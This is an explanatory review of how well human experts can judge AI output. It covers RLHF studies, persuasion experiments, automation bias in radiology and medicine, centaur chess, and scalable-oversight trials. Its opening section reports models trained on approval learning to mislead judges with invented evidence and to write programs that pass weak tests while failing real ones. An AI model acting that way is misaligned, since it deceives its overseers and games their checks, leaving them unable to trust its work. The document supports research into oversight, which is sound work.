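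### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The best-known test is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and had people judge the output before and after RLHF. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output:

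| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

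Other researchers later found serious problems with the training. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The critics repeated the second reading set-up with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result.

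*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes the original researchers' reply. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real supervisors, who have no time to check a long source. Many reviewers do work that way, but this doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't see the passage either. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the code cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

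The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their retrained model would fool people. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. Neither the model nor its judge could see the facts in the original reading experiment, but both could in the corrected version, where training made the model more accurate. Neither experiment tested the case of a superhuman system, which can often find the truth when its judge can't check it.

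### What the debate champions lost

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. Both were trying to persuade ordinary participants in online surveys, so the result does not show how easily AI can persuade experts.

In the main comparison, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI or one of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

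The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had by then spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

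Opinions about policy have no answer key, so changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily mean misleading them. The participants also had no particular expertise and little reason to check anything. A mathematician refereeing a proof can refuse to accept a step until it follows, however long the proof is. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI can argue a specialist out of a sound technical objection. But a reviewer with one hour can check only some of the claims in a long report, and the unchecked ones may still make it seem thorough. The average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but that decline doesn't help much when an evaluator records verdicts the same day.

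In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to technical judgement by using quiz questions with right answers. Quiz takers chose between two options while chatting with a persuader, and earned money for correct answers. They chose the wrong option 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a paid human did. Some would have chosen it anyway, so neither figure measures persuasion alone.

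Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions, presumably because about half of its advice was bad and people noticed. People using a system that is wrong once in a hundred answers would have far less warning that its advice can be bad.

### Trusting the machine over the evidence

Suppose a system gives wrong answers 1% of the time, a proper check takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. The reviewer will find about one error in every 56 hours of checking. Because any single answer is very likely to be right, people understandably stop checking carefully. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to contrary evidence.

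The clearest demonstration among experts comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

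| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group was still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which is too few to say precisely how much experience protects. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap is due to right suggestions helping the radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that these readings had no consequences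 for patients. Radiologists might accept wrong suggestions more often if errors were rarer, because they would have less reason to be suspicious.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which appeared in July 2026.

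The readers kept looking, with 0.44 fixations per second on those cancers compared with 0.47 without AI. They probably saw much the same things but gave them less weight. If so, telling reviewers to look harder may not help much.

Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. A skilled reader can inspect a falsely marked spot and dismiss it, but when an AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to direct the reader to it.

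Language models give advice in fluent prose, and checking a diagnosis can take nearly as much reasoning as making one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

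The scores average all six cases, so the harm on the three corrupted ones was probably about twice as large as the overall gap. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

Evaluators can't rely on experts to notice when they are deferring to an AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence didn't vary with the tool's accuracy. Hiding that advice comes from an AI may not help. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

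### Rejecting answers that were right

Experts also reject correct answers. In the mammography experiment, radiologists chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, and the very experienced did so 17.7% of the time. At the very experienced group's rates, a reader reviewing 1,000 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, would correct about 5 errors and overrule about 175 right answers. Some of these rejections are ordinary disagreements over borderline images, so they needn't reflect distrust of machines. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiology societies call rejecting a system's information too readily "algorithmic aversion."

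Physicians may also have wasted good advice in a trial that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't measure which of these happened, so it is weaker evidence than the mammography figures that experts reject correct advice.

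Making reviewers more suspicious is therefore a poor general remedy, because they would probably reject more correct answers as well as catch more wrong ones. An evaluator who tries any of the precautions below should measure both effects.

### Precautions and their costs

The evaluator can have experts record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that they can't defer to it. A radiologist would categorise the mammogram, then see the AI's category and decide whether to change their own. Comparing the two records shows how often the AI's answer corrected the expert and how often the expert deferred to a wrong answer. For example, an expert might change 30 verdicts, 20 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong.

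Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system that follows this order and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess a case independently, and then the AI writes a synthesis of the two assessments. The synthesis saves the clinician some work, but it could also let the AI persuade the clinician, which the independent assessments were meant to prevent.

Having experts form their own answer before they see the AI's takes more of their time, and it may make them cling to their first opinion and reject a better one. It is also impossible when the expert can't produce an answer. For example, no one could have expected a referee to disprove the unit distance conjecture before reading the disproof. In such cases, before reading the AI's answer, the expert can write down what a correct answer would have to explain and where an attempt is most likely to fail.

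To strip style, an editor puts every answer into the same plain form, such as a short list of claims with the evidence for each. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a length limit removed the AI's lead over the debaters, which is indirect evidence that stripping style helps. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so short answers can mislead too. Editing also takes time and may remove the detail that would have exposed an error. For programs, the editor could ask for clearly separated parts, so that the reviewer can follow the logic instead of relying on a few tests.

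If an answer is too long to check fully, the reviewer should choose claims to check at random, because the ones that catch the eye may be the ones the system presents best. Suppose an answer makes 37 claims, as the AI did in a typical conversation, and 5 are false. Checking five at random will catch at least one false claim 54% of the time, and checking ten will do so 81% of the time. But ten random checks would miss a single fatal error 73% of the time.

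An expert can better catch convincing but wrong answers by starting with the weakest step, which in AI proofs is often the hardest one. The expert should name the step most likely to fail before asking the system to do the same, because the system could direct attention to a harmless step. The drawback is that errors in routine steps get less attention.

Asking the system to justify a step can mislead the expert. Sánchez warns that an explanation produced after the fact can raise trust without helping a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones. The expert should instead ask for something they can test, such as a numerical example or the exact passage in a cited paper.

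Paying for found errors gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the trained models still fooled them, so money doesn't make up for a lack of time or ability. Paying for every objection would encourage false ones, so the evaluator should pay only for errors that someone else confirms and charge a smaller amount for objections that fail. With a reward of £90 and a charge of £10, reviewers can expect to gain from any objection they think has more than a 10% chance of being right. Someone then has to investigate many wrong objections, which may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a marketing plan.

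A strong system makes few errors, so reviewers would seldom collect the reward for finding one. Planting known errors among the answers gives them more to find, and telling them afterwards which ones they missed teaches them not to trust the system blindly. Planted errors also make reviewers more alert, which is welcome here. The evaluator has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the answers.

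These precautions help the judge assess a given answer, but they don't stop developers from selecting systems because judges approve of their answers. If a developer uses a panel's ratings to train a system or choose a version, a second panel with the same tastes will be fooled in the same way. The evaluator needs to check a random sample of answers with a different, slower method, and should compare the versions before and after training. If approval has risen much more than correctness, the system has probably improved more at convincing judges than at answering correctly.

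An automatic detector can't yet replace that check. Wen and colleagues tested one that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's team's own model.

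## Testing whether a human adds anything to a stronger machine

An expert who can overrule a strong system may correct its mistakes or change its right answers to wrong ones. Chess has the longest record of people working with machines stronger than themselves, and commentators often cite it as proof that a human still adds something. In 2005, teams of a human and a chess program, called *centaurs*, usually beat programs playing alone. The evidence from later years is weaker, and no tournament has resembled the match that would settle the question today.

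### Advanced Chess

After Deep Blue beat him, Kasparov proposed games in which each player could consult a computer, and called this Advanced Chess. In 1998 he played six such games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and they tied 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov attributed the change to the machines cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics. The Independent, which called the event "utterly futile", reported that he won the match in a five-minute playoff, which was too fast for either man to use his computer.

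Ten games are too few to show how much the computers narrowed the gap, but Kasparov's explanation is plausible, since a program can warn both players of the same blunders. The match can't show whether a human helps a machine, because each side was a human with a computer. Testing that would require a program to play without a human.

### Two amateurs and three computers

Some programs played without human help in the PAL/CSS freestyle chess tournaments, eight online events that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could use any software, hardware or human advice.

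Kasparov's account of the first event is the most famous story about human-machine teams. He said these teams dominated even the strongest computers, and that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop outplayed Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. In his account, two American amateurs with three computers then beat the grandmasters as well. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

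ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) confirms that the amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, played as "ZackS" and won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, both ordinary club ratings. Some people suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov himself, was secretly helping them, but both Kasparov and the amateurs denied it.

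Only one of Hydra's two results in the Freestyle tournament is evidence about a computer playing alone. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) includes an interview with Hydra's team, who had entered two versions. The 16-processor machine played entirely alone and scored 3½ out of 8. The 32-processor machine scored 4, but people intervened in its games, and it was running software that the team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested.

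Another unaided machine, the four-processor server Dieb Fritz, did better and reached the last eight, where it lost to a grandmaster using a less powerful computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the other seven quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Even leaving ZackS aside, that is decent evidence that a strong player could improve on the programs of 2005.

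"Weak human" is also misleading. Stephen, a statistician, was weak at unaided chess but very experienced at what the tournament tested, having played more than 10,000 games with chess programs on its server. The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three at most, from their own experience or from what the programs agreed on. Each explored different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz.

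Sometimes they overruled the machines. On move 23 of the decisive game against Dobrov, they moved the queen to force Black's queen to a worse square, although nearly every program rated a quiet pawn move higher, and they went on to win. But they had a good position by then, and much of it came from preparation. Stephen had tried the opening in hundreds of engine games and found the key pawn advance in an old correspondence game. He was still following his notes on move 17, by which point Dobrov had been thinking for several minutes at a time.

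The process also had flaws. Cramton and Stephen thought they had probably been losing one of their quarter-final games, and in the next game they argued about a move and lost their advantage. With a little less luck, they would not have had the result on which the rule is based.

Their later results suggest skill, but not a method that beat everyone. ZackS finished seventh of ten in the final of the fifth event and 54th of 112 in the main stage of the sixth. Cramton, playing under another name, qualified for the final of the eighth, according to ChessBase. Testing Kasparov's rule properly would have required giving other players the same method, or giving Cramton and Stephen a worse one. Nobody did this, so we can't tell how much of their win came from their process and how much from preparation, knowledge of the programs, and luck.

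### Later freestyle tournaments

Grandmasters soon found the format harder. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in several of the events he reported on, writes in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that most of the titled players at the fourth event, in 2006, lost out to computer experts with powerful machines.

Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician with a rating of 2163, well below master level, won the fifth. In *Freestyle Chess* (Nickel, 2007), he explains that he used a single engine, the part of a program that chooses moves. One copy, on a borrowed fast computer, searched for the best move as deeply as it could, while another showed two to four alternatives. Nielsen thought the important thing was to know which positions his engine misjudged and which lines it neglected. He doubted that a second or third engine would add much for someone who knew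 that. So if there was a better process, it wasn't simply consulting several programs, as ZackS had.

An unrated player led the runners-up, and the only grandmaster in the final came ninth of ten, using a slower computer than most. Two entrants had qualified by letting their engines play alone but switched to centaur play for the final. Nickel inferred that they feared opponents would prepare traps for an automatic engine. One of the two entrants tied for third and the other came last.

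The sixth event, also in 2007, came closest to a real contest between centaurs and machines. The program Rybka, running alone on 32 processors under the name Mission Control, finished first of 112 entrants in the main stage without losing a game. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone.

Three weeks later, Mission Control came only sixth in the final. The winner was a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka and presumably knew its weaknesses better than anyone. In the first round, another team led Mission Control into a sharp opening line for which it was poorly prepared. It kept moving quickly when it needed more time, and its opponent began an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later, too far ahead for the machine to find in time. *Rajlich wins Sixth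 PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) presents the game as a model of how a centaur can exploit an engine's limited search depth. It is a good example, but a deeper search might also have found the sacrifice.

The final standings are weaker evidence than they look. Mission Control scored 4 out of 9, 1.5 points behind the teams tied for second. Because 62% of the games were draws, luck alone would typically move a nine-game score by about 0.9 points and the difference between two scores by about 1.3. One of the second-place teams also barely counted as a centaur, since its human took part in only two of the nine games.

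### Regan's comparison with programs playing alone

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves rather than counting wins. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 update of an earlier study, he analysed all eight PAL/CSS tournaments and a large collection of games between programs. He scored the moves with Stockfish 4, released that year, and left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

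Each data point was one player's or program's performance over at least 100 moves. Regan measured how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice and how much value they lost on average, based on Stockfish's evaluations. He calculated both a raw and a scaled average loss, because players make larger raw errors when the position is already lopsided.

Regan had 850 freestyle performances and 849 by programs alone from 2005 to 2008, so if the two groups were equally good, each should fill about half of any list of the best. Freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than half on both measures of average error. When he added programs from the following five years, freestyle kept its lead in matching and was closer to parity on error.

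The 2014 study by Regan, Biswas and Zhou found that people in freestyle games steered towards positions with one clearly best move, which may explain why teams matched Stockfish so much more often without making smaller errors. Matching an analyser is easy in such positions, whereas in a quiet position with five good moves, a program can choose the analyser's third-ranked move and lose almost nothing. The teams' higher match rate may therefore reflect the kind of position humans prefer more than how well they play it. Average error is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, and on that measure the humans gave no clear advantage.

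Regan had several reservations of his own. He had used Rybka for his first version, and many freestyle teams had consulted earlier versions of Rybka, which could have inflated their scores. Switching to Stockfish reduced that problem, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed in those years. But Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan argues that it can still compare the overall quality of play, just as a coarse net can show which of two lakes holds more particles even if most slip through. However, if a team found a move too deep for Stockfish, the move would count as an error. Adding programs from after 2008 was also unfair to freestyle, whose last tournament ended before those programs existed.

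The tournaments create two more difficulties. Nickel estimates that about half the entrants in the sixth freestyle event let their engines play automatically, which would hide some of any human contribution. The programs with the lowest average error also played under a different time limit. Their test matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. With equal time, the teams might have had the lower average error.

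### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any program they like. If patient human analysis can add something, it should show up in their games.

The American player Jon Edwards won the federation's 32nd world championship. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he reports that he won only two games in the final, one of them because of a clerical error. By comparison, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

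Until a few years earlier, Edwards had been able to improve on the engines' advice. In one game, a book and the engines of the time both recommended castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the defender could draw that endgame by blocking the position completely. He moved a rook instead and won a different endgame that was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He says this changed when neural-network engines arrived.

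In the world final, Edwards tried a longer plan against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to lure one of Black's pawns down the board, step by step, and then attack on the other side. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to the square he wanted. He believed he could force it forward again, but only by going more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119. Edwards may well have seen further than his engine, but this didn't change the result.

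Draws have become more common in fast computer-assisted chess as well. The fifth and sixth freestyle finals had draw rates of 67% and 62%, and only 5 of the 28 games among the top eight teams in the fifth had a winner. A decade later, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, the forum users Ozymandias and Steamhammer discussed an online tournament open to both centaurs and engines. Ozymandias, who was playing in it, put the draw rate at 89%. By his tally, two entrants in engine mode had 11½ points after 20 rounds and the best centaurs had 11, a gap too small to show that either group was stronger. He had corrected some results for disconnections and mouse slips, and warned that the recorded playing modes weren't always right.

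Players disagree about whether a human adds anything to an engine. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, said he was ranked ninth in the country while using a computer he had owned since 2008. He said that copying an engine's moves could earn a decent rating, but not a place at the top. He had his engine examine his own ideas and moves that neither he nor the engine had considered, and he sorted the candidates by type of piece to avoid overlooking any. One reader replied that a five-year-old with 200 processor cores would crush any centaur with 100. Another pointed out that none of the big machines in the previous year's tournament had beaten a top centaur on weaker hardware. But nearly nine in ten games were drawn, so wins of any kind were rare.

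Morrow's success on an old computer is the better argument, since his hardware can't explain it. But a correspondence rating compares one centaur with others, some of whom are careless or play too many games at once. He may have done well by working harder than they did, and an engine that ran for just as long might have done as well. His forecasts have also held up poorly. He doubted that AlphaZero would reach the semi-finals of an engine tournament, and thought that similar programs wouldn't catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Five years later, Edwards said neural-network engines were the reason he could hardly win any more.

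I think people who knew their programs well probably improved on them in 2005, and may still have done so in 2007. Since then, the programs have come so close to perfect results that people have little left to add. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most players believe, a machine that never loses will always draw against an opponent that never errs, and a human partner can't improve that score. A human could still understand some positions better than the machine, but the results wouldn't show it.

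### A match that would settle it

A fair match would give both sides the same engine, hardware, opening library and time, but let a human help only one of them. A third entrant would play without a human but with extra computing that cost as much as the human's time. If it did as well as the centaur, more hardware could have replaced the human. A fourth could automate ZackS's or Morrow's routine by comparing several engines and having them analyze moves they had rejected. If that entrant matched the centaur, Kasparov would be right that process matters, but the process wouldn't need a person.

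The organisers should draw the opening positions at random after everyone has prepared, so that an opening trap doesn't decide the result. They should choose positions that already favour one side, which produces fewer draws, and have each pair of opponents play every position twice, swapping colours.

Without such positions, the match would need hundreds of games. Suppose 89% of games are draws and the centaur scores 52%. It then wins 7.5% of games and loses 3.5%, a substantial advantage of more than two wins for each loss. The organisers would need about 530 games to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual standard of statistical significance, and each game could last a year or more at correspondence speed.

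A less laborious way to find out where the human helps is to test only the positions where the human rejected the engine's move. The organisers save each of these positions and afterwards have strong engines play it out many times from the human's move and many times from the engine's. This method would undervalue a plan like Edwards's, however, because the engines that took over might not follow it.

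### When overriding pays

The same comparison works outside chess. A human who always accepts the machine's answer adds nothing, so any gain or loss in accuracy comes from the answers the human overrides:

change in accuracy = o × (h − m)

Here o is the share of answers that the human overrides, h is how often the human is right on those, and m is how often the machine would have been right on the same ones. Suppose a player overrides 4% of an engine's moves, and on those moves the engine is right 70% of the time and the player 40%. (The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a position may have several good moves.) The change is

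0.04 × (0.40 − 0.70) = −0.012,

a loss of 1.2 percentage points. If the engine would have been right 95% of the time on its own, the team is right 93.8% of the time. If the skills are reversed, so that the player is right on 70% of the overridden moves and the engine on 40%, the team gains 1.2 points and reaches 96.2%.

The formula doesn't include the human's accuracy on everything else. Nielsen could be far weaker than his engine and still help it, as long as he intervened mostly where it was weak. A grandmaster who was much better at chess than Nielsen could make the engine's play worse by intervening in the wrong places.

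When a question has only one right answer, an expert's change can be right only if the machine was wrong. The expert therefore can't improve accuracy unless the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides, so nobody can gain by overriding a machine more than twice as often as it errs. If a system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers and an expert overrides 40, at best the expert fixes all 10 mistakes and spoils 30 correct answers. An expert who improved accuracy last year can therefore lower it this year, without becoming less skilled, by overriding a better system as often as before.

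Some mistakes in chess and medicine matter much more than others, so an evaluator may want to measure the value gained or lost by each override instead of counting it as right or wrong. One override that prevents a fatal dose could outweigh a dozen that each cause a short delay. To calculate either measure, the evaluator has to keep the machine's original answer each time a human changes it and later find out which answer was better. Many organisations would keep only the final answer, which would make this comparison impossible.

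### Experiments outside chess

The largest body of evidence from other fields is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also worse for decision-making tasks than for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

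The override formula predicts this if most people can't tell which of a stronger system's answers are wrong. The trial described earlier, in which GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians using it, fits the same pattern.

The average doesn't show that every such team must fail. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and participants in such experiments often have little time to get used to the AI. Stephen had 10,000 games of practice, and learned after each one whether he had won. Perhaps a physician with as much practice and feedback could also learn where to intervene, but the systems have improved since those experiments, which leaves fewer mistakes to learn from.

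A developer who wants to show that experts improve a system's work can make the result look better by leaving out the system's score when it works alone. If the GPT-4 trial had lacked that score, as the match in León did, it would have shown only a small apparent benefit to physicians from using the model, and nobody would have learned that the model did far better without them.

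## Giving experts AI help with their judging

The physicians in the GPT-4 trial could ask the model anything, but nobody gave them a method for finding its mistakes. Researchers on scalable oversight have tried four main kinds of help, each of which requires a different skill from the judge. The judge can question the model about its answer, read criticisms written by an AI, watch AI systems argue for opposing answers, or judge only the cases an AI is unsure about.

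### Two baselines

Giving an expert AI help is worthwhile only if the two together do better than the AI does without the expert. Without the expert, an evaluator can either have an AI judge check the answers or accept every answer unchecked. In an experiment where people answer questions with one model's help, both options mean taking the model's answer. They differ when a separate AI judge checks a strong system. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time and the AI judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time. If adding an expert raises the accuracy of the verdicts to 97%, they are better than the AI judge's alone but still less accurate than accepting every answer.

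Accepting everything catches no errors, though, and a missed error may cost far more than a false alarm. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, s the detection rate, f the false rejection rate, and k the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a false rejection. Ignoring the expert's time, checking is better than accepting everything if

e × s × k > (1 − e) × f.

If a system gets 1% of answers wrong, an expert who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 16.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true of drug doses but probably isn't of marketing copy. If AI help cut the false rejection rate to 2% and the expert still caught 60% of errors, the threshold would fall to 3.3 times.

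### Questioning the model

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. It is called that because the model's ability falls between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the specialists who check the results. The hope is to find methods reliable enough to use without the specialists' check, which nobody could provide for a superhuman system.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version in 2022, using an existing answer key instead of specialists. Participants chatted with the model about either exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY benchmark. They had only five minutes to read each story.

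| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had beaten the model unaided, scoring 84% in one group and 89% in the other. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but the exclusion also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible with a superhuman system, although their scores barely improved from the first half to the second. Participants were also overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time.

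Participants learned to ask the model for specific facts before asking for its answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked about each option separately, clearing the model's memory in between, to see if it contradicted itself. These techniques work only if the judge knows something the model doesn't, or if the model's mistakes show up as contradictions.

A simpler strategy may explain much of the exam result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers on the others. Someone who knows 40% of the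 answers, and defers to a model that is right on 60% of the rest, scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% without catching any of the model's mistakes. The advantage of this strategy disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions take more messages and produce more wrong answers. On the reading task, the number of messages made no difference. Participants couldn't have known those answers beforehand, but they could ask for a quotation and look for it in the story, so that result is probably better evidence of real checking.

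### When the judge has no knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer themselves. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. For each question, they guessed an answer, questioned the model using techniques from Bowman's experiment, and answered again, which took about seven minutes in total.

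People scored 55% alone and 71% after consulting the model. Accepting its answer every time would have scored 75%, and that four-point difference is too large to put down to chance. People answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but the published counts imply that they answered wrongly on about 100 of the 576 it got right. In effect, they had a detection rate of 38% and a false rejection rate of 18%. The 38% overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them.

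Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no reliable gain. They were also less inclined overall to move towards the model's answer. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming. The benefit would also be smaller with a better model, which gives fewer wrong answers.

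Study 2 gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's reasoned answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions scored 73% and the others 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. The suggestions weren't very good. Specialists examined those for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% would help a non-specialist find the right answer.

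Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it, and one felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

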